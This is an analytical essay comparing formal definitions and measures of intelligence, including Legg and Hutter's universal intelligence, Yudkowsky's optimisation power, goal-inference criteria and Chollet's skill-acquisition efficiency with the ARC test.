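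A bad reference machine can also make AIXI itself act badly, because AIXI takes its initial beliefs from that machine. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner that works like AIXI has a routine of cleaning the hall and never entering the bedroom, and its reference machine gives great weight to a world in which entering the bedroom ends all reward for ever. Everything the robot sees in the hall fits that world as well as it fits the real one, so its belief that the bedroom is fatal never weakens. If we set the threshold in Leike and Hutter's construction at 0.01, the robot is about 99 per cent sure that the bedroom is fatal and can expect a reward of at most 0.0099 from going in. It therefore stays in the hall as long as it expects a reward of more than 0.01 there.

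This is why the reassuring result about prediction doesn't carry over to agents. A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, but an agent sees only the consequences of what it does. The same construction shows that for any computable policy, including "do nothing", there is a machine on which that policy scores within ε of the maximum. AIXI's Pareto optimality doesn't help either, because every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, as Leike and Hutter proved. Wherever a policy diverges from a rival, one can write an environment that rewards the policy and punishes the rival.

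The obvious repair is to require a natural reference machine, but nobody has a satisfactory account of what makes one natural. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to rank universal machines by how short a program each needs to simulate the others, and found that the calculation has no stable solution. Another idea is to admit only machines that can imitate a standard machine, and be imitated by it, using short programs. This excludes fewer machines than one might hope. By Leike and Hutter's figures, the machine that deters the robot from exploring needs about seven bits to imitate an ordinary one, and imitation in the other direction takes little more than a description of the ordinary machine and the routine. Someone would also still have to choose the standard machine.

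Legg and Veness offer a more practical defence. If agents may practise on sampled environments before the test, a very powerful one such as AIXI should do well on any reference machine, provided it is willing to try both doors to find out which to take. They concede that the choice of machine still matters for more limited agents. But they expected a simple machine to give sensible results, and BF did. Changing the number of symbols on its tape, the order of its outputs or the time limit made no qualitative difference, though they admit that this is one data point.

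Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, suggest that the dependence on the choice of machine could be a feature. There may be many kinds of intelligence, and with a machine on which chess-like environments have short programs, the formula would measure intelligence at chess. This is a reasonable use of the formula, but it gives up the idea of one universal score. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024) concludes more harshly from Leike's result that complexity is a property of a description's form, not of the described thing's behaviour, so a simple description is no guide to performance.

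Leike and Hutter's theorems show that the formula doesn't define a specific measure until someone chooses a reference machine, and that the theory gives no reason to choose one over another. They don't show that a simple machine that wasn't chosen to skew the results would rank agents absurdly.

### Do simple environments count for too much?

Alexander objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those at or below 100 bits almost completely determine an agent's score. Some such cut-off must exist because the weights have a finite sum, but Alexander doesn't derive the figure of 100, and the weight may be spread more widely than that figure suggests. When Legg and Veness sampled 200,000 BF environments, almost 40 per cent had programs of ten symbols or fewer, but a significant share had programs of 20 or more. Once programs reached about 30 symbols, many of the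 environments looked incomprehensible to them.

Alexander instead proposes comparing two agents by an election, in which each environment votes for the agent that earns more reward there, or for a tie. The size of the margin doesn't matter. Alexander defends this by pointing out that multiplying all of an environment's rewards by 10,000 leaves the environment otherwise unchanged.

Counting the votes is the hard part, because there are infinitely many of them. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with finitely many voters and at least three options, any voting rule that meets a few reasonable conditions makes one voter a dictator. With infinitely many voters there is a way out, using what mathematicians call a free **ultrafilter**. This is a rule that says which sets of environments form a winning coalition. It has to meet the following conditions:

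- The empty set loses, and so does any single environment.
- Adding environments to a winning coalition never makes it lose.
- The environments that two winning coalitions have in common also form a winning coalition.
- Of any set and its complement, exactly one wins.

Agent A is more intelligent than agent B if the environments where A earns more reward form a winning coalition. Every pair of deterministic agents then has a definite ranking, and if A ranks above B and B ranks above C, A ranks above C. Alexander also proved theorems about teams. Suppose a team hands control to one member if the first observation is an even number and to the other if it is odd. If each member is more intelligent than its counterpart in a rival team, the first team is more intelligent than the second. Alexander leaves open whether the same holds for Legg and Hutter's measure.

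This repair has drastic consequences, however. Under a free ultrafilter, no finite set of environments can decide which of two agents is more intelligent. There are only finitely many environments of up to 100 bits, so if each is listed only once, an agent could do far better than its rival in all of them, do slightly worse everywhere else, and be ranked as less intelligent. The ultrafilter also ranks teams oddly, because either the even-numbered environments or the odd-numbered ones decide every comparison, and results in the other half are ignored. If one member is brilliant only in even environments and the other only in odd ones, their team is brilliant everywhere but ranks the same as one of its members.

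Different free ultrafilters can also disagree about which agent is more intelligent, and mathematicians have proved that nobody can construct one explicitly. Alexander accepts that the comparisons are purely theoretical and that Legg and Hutter's measure is easier to compute with. The election removes the bias towards simple environments, but it needs an arbitrary choice of ultrafilter, which is even harder to inspect than a reference machine.

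### Where the reward comes from

Because the rewards are part of the environment, someone outside the agent has to decide what counts as success. Chen adds that defining intelligence by external rewards favours selfishness and short-sightedness. One reply is to put the reward inside the agent, for example by treating the avoidance of surprise as its reward. Chen thinks this answers part of the criticism, but nobody can measure such a reward directly.

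*Intervention Complexity as a Canonical Reward and a Measure of Intelligence* (McCane, 2026) proposes a standard reward derived from the environment itself, called **intervention complexity**. It is defined relative to a resource function ρ, which specifies the resource being measured, such as program length, execution time or energy. Each choice of ρ gives a universal reward with five properties that McCane considers natural: environment-derivedness, universality, minimality, sensitivity and achievement preference. McCane presents this family of rewards as a way to complete Legg and Hutter's framework without any outside judgement about what is good.

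McCane also replaces the single score with two. Competence is how well an agent performs compared with an optimal, all-knowing agent, and learning efficiency is how quickly its competence improves with experience. A robot that arrives with a perfect map of the flat and one that maps it in ten minutes could end up equally competent, but their learning efficiency would differ.

The main theorem shows that intervention complexity is computable in polynomial time when measured by the number of actions, but uncomputable when measured by program length without an oracle (an imaginary helper that supplies information the agent lacks). Polynomial time means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. McCane interprets the gap between the versions with and without an oracle as the amount of information that learning has to provide.

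This improves on an arbitrary list of rewards, but it still requires outside judgement. McCane describes ρ as encoding an inductive bias, and somebody has to choose it. A robot that saves energy by taking a long time may do well on one scale and badly on another. The theorem shows that the choice of ρ determines whether anyone can calculate the measure at all. If ρ is program length, someone must again choose which machine to measure it on. A preference for achievement is also a view about what agents should do, even if most people would share it.

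Alexander and Hutter address a narrower problem, that the original measure has rewards but no punishments. They allow rewards between −1 and 1 and give every agent a **dual**, which behaves as the agent would if it mistook rewards for punishments and vice versa. Every environment also has a dual, with the signs of its rewards reversed. If an agent earns 0.6 in an environment, its dual earns −0.6 in the dual environment.

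They then construct reference machines on which an environment and its dual are always equally complex. Every program on such a machine begins with a keyword, POS or NEG, that sets its sign convention. The dual of an agent that scores 0.3 then scores −0.3, and any agent that ignores its rewards scores exactly zero. For example, a robot that always drives forward may score well in one flat, but its score in the flat's dual cancels this out. On an asymmetric machine the two flats could have different weights, and the robot could then score above zero despite ignoring its rewards.

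An agent that scores −0.3 could be unintelligent, or it could be skilled at getting low rewards. Getting every answer wrong on a true-or-false test takes as much knowledge as getting every answer right. Alexander and Hutter treat the score as a measure of performance and its absolute value as an equally valid measure of the ability to push rewards consistently in either direction. The symmetry requirement also rules out some bad reference machines, but not all. Their paper describes a symmetric machine on which a single environment and its dual dominate the score.

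### Charging for computation

Legg and Hutter deliberately left computing resources out of their measure, but a few short rules can take an immense amount of work to think through. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes this point about AIXI and proposes a **work-bounded complexity** that takes the agent's own work into account. For a task τ, a required level of performance q and a work budget B, this is the length of the shortest extra input that would let the agent, starting from its current state, reach q without exceeding B. Work includes reading observations, deciding which computations to run, storing or using their results and updating beliefs.

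Suppose a robot has to clean 90 per cent of a flat. With a large work budget it can work out a good route and may need no extra input, but with a small one it may need someone to give it the route. Raising the budget never increases the input it needs, because any input that is enough for a small budget is also enough for a larger one. The definition also gives a reason to build up resources, since an agent that works on a map now may need less work for many later decisions. *From Grind to Grasp* also counts the effort of choosing what to build and keep.

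This complexity therefore takes the work of thinking into account, but it describes what an agent lacks for one task, at one standard and within one limit on work. A general measure of intelligence would still require choosing which tasks matter, how well an agent should do them and how much work is reasonable.

### Which objections survive

The objection that the measure is uncomputable has the best answer. Legg and Veness showed that sampling gives usable estimates, and the nearly optimal version of AIXI avoids the worst theoretical problems. Alexander and Hutter's symmetric machines also correct how the measure treats punishment and agents that succeed by luck.

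The other repairs mostly move the arbitrary choice somewhere else. Alexander replaces the weights with an ultrafilter, McCane replaces the reward with a resource function, and work-bounded complexity requires choosing a task, a standard and a budget. Leike and Hutter's result is the most damaging because it applies to the weighting that makes the measure universal. Genewein and colleagues still present the measure as a formal definition of intelligence, but they rightly qualify AIXI's optimality by saying that no other agent can expect more reward "under this prior". Anyone who calls one agent more intelligent than another without that qualification has to defend the prior.

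## Is intelligence the power to bring about a goal?

Legg and Hutter have to weight every computable environment to score an agent. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who gave AI its name, defined intelligence more simply in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Suppose two people want to move a piano. One is very strong, and the other thinks of borrowing a trolley. Both can achieve the goal, but only thinking of the trolley belongs to the computational part of that ability.

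McCarthy didn't think this settled the matter. He answered "Not yet" to the question of whether there was a solid definition that didn't refer to human intelligence, because nobody could say in general which computational procedures should be called intelligent. Unlike Legg and Hutter, he also cared how a program got its results. If a computer needed an enormous amount of computation to match people at chess, he took this as a sign that its designers didn't understand the mechanisms chess requires.

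The definition also leaves "goal" unexplained. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, addressed this in a 2016 essay that Matuschak summarises in *Rich Sutton*. Sutton borrowed the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that whether a system has a goal depends on the relation between the system and an observer. For example, someone who lives in a house does best to think of its thermostat as trying to keep the rooms at 20 degrees, while a technician repairing it does better to think about its switch and sensor. In Sutton's 2020 paper on the subject, as mkschleg's *sutton2020john* summarises it, a system has a goal if it is more useful to think about the results it produces than about how it works inside.

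This avoids an argument about what thermostats want, which can't be settled, but it makes intelligence partly relative to the observer. An engineer with a complete simulation of a robot vacuum cleaner might never need to mention its goals, but its owner would struggle to describe what it does without them. In practice observers mostly agree, because hardly anyone can predict the behaviour of a person or a crow from its mechanisms.

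Sutton has since applied the idea more strictly. In the interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that having a goal is "the essence of intelligence" and that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have none. Patel suggested that their goal was to predict the next token, or piece of text. Sutton replied that this doesn't count, because predicting the tokens doesn't influence them. His objection fits a model learning from a fixed body of text, but it is weaker for a model that writes and runs programs, whose output changes what it reads next. When a user can predict that such a model will fix a bug but not which edits it will make, Sutton's criterion implies that the model has a goal. Sutton did allow that systems for mathematics can have the goal of finding a proof.

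### How small a target?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, proposed a way to put a number on goal achievement. The method, which Yudkowsky (2008) set out in *Optimization* and developed a month later in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), needs a list of possible outcomes, a way to count or weight them, and the system's order of preference among them. Take the outcome that the system achieved and find the share of all outcomes that are at least as good. The smaller the share, the greater the **optimisation power**:

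**optimisation power = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)**

The logarithm turns the share into bits. Each extra bit halves the share, so 20 bits corresponds to a share of roughly one in a million.

A Rubik's cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, and only one of them is solved. Someone who wants it solved and solves it has achieved a 1 in 4.3 × 10¹⁹ outcome, which scores about 65 bits. Suppose the person prefers arrangements that are fewer turns from the solution, and stops one turn short. Eighteen arrangements are one turn from solved, so 19 are at least as good, counting the solved one, and the score drops to about 61 bits. If the person cares only whether the cube is solved, stopping one turn short scores zero, because every arrangement is at least as good as that one.

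The answer also depends on how we weight the outcomes. Divide the vacuum cleaner's flat into 16 squares, each clean or dirty. If all 65,536 combinations count equally, a spotless floor is worth 16 bits. But dust builds up by itself. If each square would have only a one-in-four chance of being clean without the robot, the same floor is worth 32 bits. Yudkowsky describes the comparison both as a random selection from the space and as what would happen in the absence of optimisation, and these can differ a great deal. A scrambled cube that nobody touches stays scrambled, so by the second standard solving it is infinitely improbable. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of such measures, makes the choice explicit by including a default distribution, which can represent either doing nothing or taking some default action. (Later proposals apply a similar comparison to whole trajectories.)

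The score also rewards luck. A lottery winner who beat odds of a million to one has scored 20 bits by buying a ticket. One reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* suggested averaging the score over the outcomes expected when the optimiser is present, which reduces the ticket-buyer's score to almost nothing. Averaging also stops a machine that solves two cubes from counting as twice as powerful as it was after the first. The machine has exerted 130 bits of optimisation in total, but its power is still 65 bits.

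Shane Legg raised a more serious objection in the comments on *Optimization*. A tiny target in a huge space can be trivial to hit if the space has a simple structure. For example, a program that always steps uphill will find the top of a smooth hill a thousand miles wide, and widening the hill adds bits without making the problem harder. Another reader compared two tasks that each require an output of 10 million bits. In one, all the bits must be the same, so only two outputs are acceptable and the score is 9,999,999 bits. The other requires a pleasant song, which is harder to write but scores lower because far more outputs are acceptable. The measure can also give a very low score to an enormous effort. An AI whose only goal is that a certain coin not land heads can't score more than about one bit, even if it vaporises the coin and then builds machinery around the Sun to make sure.

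Yudkowsky replied that we should distinguish how difficult a problem feels, how much optimisation power goes into the outcome, and how much intelligence the solver used. The identical bits seem easy because a person sees the rule at once. Someone who had to guess outputs and was told only "right" or "wrong" would find that task harder than the other. This is a reasonable defence of the number as a measure of results, but it means accepting Legg's main point that a high score doesn't show that a powerful mind produced the result.

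### Many domains and few resources

Yudkowsky therefore defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". *Playing Taboo with Intelligence* illustrates "cross-domain" with bees, which build hives, and beavers, which build dams. Neither builds what the other does, but a person who watches both can build a dam with a honeycomb structure. The cross-domain requirement excludes the hill-climbing program if it can do nothing else. It also brings back the difficulty of averaging over environments, because someone has to decide which domains count and how much. One of Yudkowsky's readers proposed weighting them by simplicity on a simple reference machine, but Leike and Hutter's objection applies to that proposal too.

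Yudkowsky suggested measuring efficiency by dividing optimisation power by the resources used. Evolution produced the butterfly, which no engineer can yet build, but it took millions of species and vast amounts of time, so Yudkowsky calls evolution stupid by human standards.

Taken literally, the division gives strange results. Suppose one robot cleans all 16 squares, for 16 bits, and uses 20 watt-hours of electricity. Another misses a square, which lowers its score to 11.9 bits, but uses only 10 watt-hours, so it gets more bits per watt-hour. A timer that turns off a lamp, for one bit, using a thousandth of a watt-hour, gets 1,000 bits per watt-hour, while each robot gets about one. A more sensible method is to give every system the same budget and compare what each achieves, though the order may still change with the budget, as it did for the quick agent and the explorer.

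### Prediction and steering

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares divide the work of intelligence into **prediction**, anticipating what will happen, and **steering**, choosing actions that lead to a preferred outcome. An online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, counts anything that does this work as intelligent, however it works inside. It draws an analogy with engines, since a rocket engine and a hamster in a wheel have little in common inside but both turn other kinds of energy into motion. The stock market, for example, predicts company share prices better than almost any individual, and the chess program Stockfish steers the board towards checkmate.

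Yudkowsky and Soares argue that we can score prediction objectively. Suppose an AI thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the sky is blue. If its score is the probability it assigned to the truth, an honest answer scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average, while claiming certainty scores 0.8, so the rule teaches the AI to exaggerate. (The supplement gives 0.64 for honesty, omitting the second term.) A logarithmic score avoids this. With logarithms to base 2, the honest answer loses 0.72 points on average, an answer of 99 per cent loses 1.34, and false certainty eventually incurs an infinite loss. The logarithmic rule also gives the same total whether we ask about the sky's colour and the ground's wetness together or one after the other. Since there is only one reality to predict, good predictors with the same information tend to converge.

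People can be equally good at steering events toward a goal and still have different goals. Two equally skilled generals, for example, may be trying to defeat each other. If Alice wants a pepperoni pizza and Bob wants a pineapple one, a pineapple pizza is a failure for Alice and a success for Bob. Some of the skill is still general, since an instructor can teach people to drive without knowing where they will want to go.

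Yudkowsky and Soares support the division with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. They say it shows, roughly, that anything that pursues some outcomes over others is either inefficient or well described by a set of probabilities and a utility function, which states how much it values each outcome. The theorem itself takes the probabilities as given and derives only the utilities, though Leonard Savage later derived both. Neither result implies that a real mind has one part for predicting and another for steering. In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares accept this and point out that good prediction itself requires steering. For example, a physicist who wants to predict how a new material will behave has to plan an experiment, and may have to find stronger magnets halfway through.

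The division explains why making an AI more capable should improve its forecasts without improving its aims. It is less complete as a measure of intelligence. The logarithmic rule can rank forecasters on a given set of questions, but it can't determine whether share prices matter more than the weather. Someone still has to choose a goal before measuring how well a system pursues it.

### Was Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived?

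In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, published in May, Patel (2026) objects to defining intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. Patel had given this definition when asked what intelligence is. The questioner then asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel accepted the point and added that, by this definition, Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived.

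Patel argues that games such as Go and Diplomacy give us the wrong idea of power, because their designers built them to reward strategic reasoning. In real life, power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, although a Britain full of people like Trevithick could build a global empire. Patel expects automated firms to win through ordinary capitalist competition, and doesn't expect a single AI to outthink everyone.

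The economist Robin Hanson made a similar objection in 2008, replying to *Measuring Optimization Power* that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely goals. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and replace the word "intelligence". They call it a slippery concept and split it into capability and power (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025), a distinction they use to argue that advanced AI won't make human labour superfluous.

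Patel's objection works against anyone who infers intelligence from a person's actual success. It is weaker against Legg and Hutter, whose agents all face the same environments from the same starting point, whereas Stalin's career was one run in one environment. If he were placed in a thousand different societies without a party or a police force, he might do well in some, but there is no reason to expect his average to be the best in history. Luck matters too, because someone usually ends up ruling a country, and whoever does will look like a brilliant optimiser afterwards.

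Some of what Patel assigns to power also belongs to intelligence. Patel contrasts power with the ability to "manipulate abstract concepts and rotate shapes", which is a narrow idea of thinking. Judging a rival's weaknesses and knowing what a crowd wants to hear are computational abilities in McCarthy's sense, and Patel agrees that a digital mind could have Trump's skills. One reader commented on Patel's post to ask whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Presumably they couldn't, so intelligence contributes to power even if charisma and the desire for power also matter. But the presidency itself isn't a skill, and averaging over a hundred reruns of the same president's term would remove the effect of luck but not the effect of holding office.

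### Can we hold position and resources fixed?

*Playing Taboo with Intelligence* imagines that Bill Gates gives someone ten billion dollars. The recipient can now achieve far more goals in far more environments, but nobody would call them more intelligent. The natural reply is to compare systems that start in the same position with the same resources. IQ tests already do this roughly, by giving everyone the same questions and the same time and not allowing calculators.

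This is easy for some machines. We can run two cleaning programs in turn on the same robot, with the same battery and the same dust, and attribute any difference in the results to the programs. The comparison is harder when it isn't clear where the system ends. A reader of *Optimization* imagined two identical computers locked underground on the Moon, only one of which has enough energy nearby to break out. The two differ in power if the energy counts as part of the system; otherwise, they are equally intelligent and one is better placed. Yudkowsky's distinction works well for the similar case of someone who loses their limbs. They become less powerful but no less intelligent, and if they still get their way, they must be very intelligent. One reply to Patel's post raises the same boundary problem for AI, which can run as thousands of nearly identical copies. A thousand copies could count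 as a thousand systems or as one system with a thousand times the computing power.

Knowledge is harder to classify than energy. In another example from the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, a village idiot learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. The idiot can now do things that wouldn't occur to Einstein, and the whole advantage is knowing the password. If the password is a resource, then a chess player's memorised openings or a doctor's training might be resources too. *Economic Definition of Intelligence* counts something as a resource if using it means giving up something else. By that test, whether something is a resource depends on the agent's goal, and using a password means giving up almost nothing. A contributor to *How to measure optimisation power* thinks no separate adjustment for resources is necessary, because the use of memory and computing time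 already affects the outcome. That may be true of a program that runs out of time, but it doesn't correct for the ten billion dollars, which improve the outcome.

Position also changes over time, partly because of intelligence. A politician's network of allies is a resource, but it may have come from 20 years of shrewd decisions. Holding it fixed throughout a comparison would remove the effect we want to measure. The fairest comparison gives two systems the same resources at the start, lets each gain or lose resources, and looks at the results after a set time. Researchers can do this with software because they can reset it and run it again. They can't put Trevithick in Stalin's position in 1924, so the question has no measurable answer for historical figures.

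### Working out what a system wants

All these comparisons require us to know the goal. If we may choose it after seeing what happened, every system is a perfect optimiser. When a robot gets stuck under the bed, we can say that its goal was to be there and that it fully succeeded. Hanson warned that, without limits on which preferences we consider, any behaviour could count as optimising something. Another reader asked whether the principle of least action, from which physicists can derive the paths of moving objects, would be infinitely intelligent, since nature always follows it.

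Yudkowsky's answer is to treat a goal as a hypothesis, which is justified if stating what a system wants, and how good it is at getting it, shortens the total description of what happens. Suppose 30 coin flips produce a random-looking sequence. Claiming that a mind wanted that sequence doesn't shorten the description, because specifying the goal takes 30 bits, as many as listing the flips. But suppose a robot can stop in any of 1,024 places and always finishes the day on its charger. Listing its final positions for 30 days takes 300 bits, at 10 bits each. If "it tries to reach its charger" takes 50 bits to state, the goal shortens the description by up to 250 bits.

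"It always stops in the same place" would be just as short, and it mentions no goal. We can choose between the two descriptions by moving the charger. If the robot goes to the new spot, the description with a goal still works and the simpler one fails. Yudkowsky's general rule is that goals are worth mentioning when we can't predict a system's intermediate steps but can predict its destination, even after disturbing it. Like Sutton's criterion, this one depends on what the observer knows, and Yudkowsky accepts that a sufficiently powerful mind might predict humans without mentioning goals.

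The harder problem is that we have to infer a system's goal and its ability from the same behaviour. If a robot never cleans the bedroom, its goal may be a clean flat and it may be bad at getting through doorways, or its goal may be only a clean hall and it may be competent. Opening the door wider would help us tell which. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) proposes using interventions to test whether a system only appears to have goals or has mechanisms that store and stabilise information about them. If such tests work, whether a system has a goal would depend less on what is convenient for the observer, but researchers would have to study the system's inner workings as well as its behaviour.

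A forum post from 2025 suggests measuring an agent's intelligence first and working out its goal afterwards. Making few staples doesn't show that a machine is stupid if its only goal is to make paperclips. With either goal, it will probably need energy, so the post provisionally defines an agent as intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve **convergent instrumental goals**, which are useful for almost any final goal. Any remaining differences between agents of the same design and equal intelligence are then candidates for their goals.

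The post illustrates this with an agent that can go left or right and then stays there for good. The agent assigns a value to each place and moves to the more valuable one. If left is worth 3 and right is worth 5, the starting point must be worth 5, because that is the best the agent can reach from it. Swapping the 3 and the 5 gives an equally competent agent that goes left, but changing only the starting point's value makes the values inconsistent. The values of left and right therefore behave like a goal, while the starting point's value follows from them.

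This method doesn't require anyone to guess an agent's goal before measuring its intelligence, but the score still depends partly on the goal. As the post acknowledges, an agent that wants to die as soon as possible will gather very little energy, however clever it is, and impatient agents will tend to score lower than patient ones. Patel's objection also applies more strongly to this proposal than to Yudkowsky's, because money and influence are themselves convergent instrumental goals. Stalin would get a high score, while a brilliant hermit who wants only to study geometry alone would get a low one.

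## Is intelligence the efficiency with which a system learns new skills?

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, defined intelligence as **skill-acquisition efficiency**, or how much new skill a system gains for the prior knowledge and experience it uses. If a robot that maps a flat for itself cleans as well as one that arrives with a map, the two deserve equal credit under a definition based on achieving goals. Chollet would give most of the credit to the robot that made its own map, because the other's skill mostly reflects the intelligence of whoever drew the map.

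### How to buy skill

Chollet argues that developers can give a system any level of skill at a task without making it better at handling anything new. They can build in knowledge, as Deep Blue's engineers did for chess, or supply data. Chollet imagines a program that plays a video game by finding the recorded screen most like the current one and pressing whichever button worked there. With unlimited data for the game, the program can become superb at it, but it will never cope with anything unlike its records.

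OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2, practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players. Within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, players who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably. It also played a restricted version of the game, with only 16 of the more than 100 characters.

We treat skill as a sign of intelligence in other people, and Chollet thinks this is reasonable. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it using abilities that would also help with other things. The inference fails for a machine that got its skill in another way. Chollet uses the same point to answer the complaint that critics raise the standard for intelligence whenever a computer masters something. He replies that the program's skill reflects the intelligence of the researchers who wrote it.

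This argument shows that skill is poor evidence of how well a system learns, but not that intelligence consists only in learning well. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts skill-acquisition efficiency as a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole intuitive notion reduces to it. Chen considers learning efficiency alongside five other definitions, but prefers one that combines predicting the future accurately with benefiting from the predictions. Chollet claims only that his definition is useful for research, not that it is the one true definition.

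### Levels of generalisation

Chollet defines **generalisation** as the ability to handle situations unlike those met before, and grades it by how unfamiliar the situations are. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible game doesn't generalise at all, because nothing about the game is uncertain. Local generalisation, or robustness, means handling new examples of a familiar kind. A robot that has practised in thousands of living rooms needs only local generalisation to clean another one. Broad generalisation, or flexibility, means handling a whole category of tasks, including situations the designers didn't foresee, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019 Chollet thought only humans, and possibly some other animals, were capable of it.

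Chollet wants to measure **developer-aware generalisation**, which counts a situation as new only if neither the system nor its developer has dealt with it before. For example, a spiral staircase would not count as new for a robot that has never seen one if its programmer wrote a rule for spiral staircases.

Even the extreme generalisation that people are capable of has limits. People are good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but when researchers asked them for the longest route, they did worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. Chollet concludes that human intelligence is specialised, and that anyone measuring intelligence has to specify which tasks the measure covers. He therefore rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to score every agent on one absolute scale, and uses the range of tasks that matter to people as the reference.

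### The formula term by term

Chollet separates the system that learns from the program it produces. In a robot vacuum cleaner, the learning software is the **intelligent system** and the cleaning routine it produces for a particular flat is the **skill program**. During training, the software can revise the routine after each attempt. The routine is then fixed and tested in new situations during evaluation. Skill is the routine's average score in evaluation, while intelligence is a property of the software.

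With slightly simplified notation, the intelligence of a system is

**I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)]**

The average covers a chosen **scope** of tasks. The threshold θ is the level of skill that counts as solving a task, and ω is how much we value solving it. A **curriculum**, C, is one possible course of training, including everything the system sees and does and all the feedback it receives. The sum includes only the curricula that lead the system to the threshold, each weighted by its probability p(C), so a system that often fails to learn scores lower.

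The remaining terms use Kolmogorov complexity, which Chollet writes as H. In this notation, H(S | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when it gets x for free. Let S be the shortest skill program that reaches the threshold. The **priors**, P, are the share of S that the system's starting state already supplies:

P = [H(S) − H(S | starting system)] / H(S)

Irrelevant knowledge hardly counts. A robot loaded with the complete works of Shakespeare has no head start at cleaning.

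**Experience**, E, adds up the relevant information that each step of training offers and the system doesn't yet have:

E = Σ [H(S | system now) − H(S | system now, new data)] / H(S)

When a lesson is repeated, the only extra experience counted against a learner is whatever it failed to absorb the first time. Repetition therefore adds to the count for a slow learner but not for a fast one that has already absorbed the lesson.

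**Generalisation difficulty**, GD, measures how far the test goes beyond the training. Let B be the shortest program that would have performed perfectly in training. Then

GD = H(S | B, starting system) / H(S)

Chollet describes GD in words as the share of S that B explains, but the formula gives the share that B leaves unexplained, which is the quantity the argument requires. If B also does well enough in the test, GD is zero and the task requires no generalisation.

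A longer program can generalise better than the shortest one that fits past data. Chollet gives an example in which the point −0.75 on a line is labelled false and 0.15 is labelled true. The very short rule "true if above zero" fits both points but mislabels the next one, −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. If −0.1 had been false, the short rule would have been right instead.

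### Two robots with equal skill

Suppose two robots have to learn to clean 90 per cent of an unfamiliar flat. The shortest program that reaches this standard is 1,000 bits long. Each robot starts with 100 bits of relevant information, so P is 0.1 for both. Every practice run offers the same 300 additional relevant bits. The quick robot absorbs them all in one run, so its experience is 0.3. The slow robot absorbs 100 bits per run and needs three runs. The first offers it 300 bits it doesn't have, the second 200 and the third 100, so its experience is 600 bits, or 0.6.

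Both robots now clean equally well. Neither has to find the 1,000-bit program, since any program that cleans well enough will do. Suppose GD is 0.6, ω × θ is 1 and training always succeeds. The quick robot scores 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.5, and the slow one scores 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.6) = 0.86. If the slow robot reached the standard only half the time, its score would fall to 0.43. Because both must first reach the same standard, a device that does almost nothing can't get the highest score by using very few resources, as the lamp timer did when we divided Yudkowsky's optimisation power by energy.

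A third robot starts with 900 of the 1,000 bits built in and learns the other 100 through practice. P + E is 1. GD can't exceed 0.1, because the starting system leaves only 100 bits unexplained, so this robot scores at most 0.1. Prior knowledge counts against it twice, because it lowers GD and adds to P. A system that could already do every task in the scope would score zero. This follows from treating intelligence as a process of learning, but it is hard to reconcile with the ordinary use of the word.

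Nobody can calculate these scores for a real robot. P, E and GD all depend on Kolmogorov complexity, which is uncomputable, and on finding the shortest program that cleans well enough. The sum requires the probability of every course that training might take, and the scope may contain infinitely many tasks. Skill is easier because we can estimate it from repeated trials. Somebody has to choose ω and θ. The choice of reference machine affects the scores less here than in Legg and Hutter's formula, because complexities appear in ratios rather than exponents. An extra eight bits hardly changes a ratio based on 1,000 bits, although a contrived machine could add far more.

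### A test made of small coloured grids

Along with the formula, Chollet published a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, 3.3 on average, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker then gets a new first grid and must construct the second, choosing its size and the colour of every cell. In one task, a red shape moves towards a blue one until they touch. In another, the test-taker has to work out which object appears most often. In the original version, grids had up to 30 × 30 cells and ten colours, and the test-taker had three attempts to get the answer exactly right.

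The formula's terms shaped the design. Every task has its own rule, and a private set of tasks stays hidden from developers, so that they can't program the answers in advance. The small number of examples limits experience. To keep priors equal, the tasks contain no words, arrows or pictures of cats, and are supposed to require only **core knowledge**, the assumptions that some developmental psychologists think humans are born with. Core knowledge covers the ideas that objects hold together, persist and affect each other by contact, and that some objects are agents with goals. It also covers small numbers and basic geometrical relations such as inside and outside.

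Chollet admitted that ARC didn't measure generalisation difficulty, that psychologists hadn't settled the list of core knowledge, and that nobody had shown that a good score predicted success at anything else. He compared his hopes for ARC with the psychologist Allen Newell's hope in 1973 that work on chess would explain human thought, and warned that ARC, like chess, might turn out to be solvable by shortcuts that don't require intelligence.

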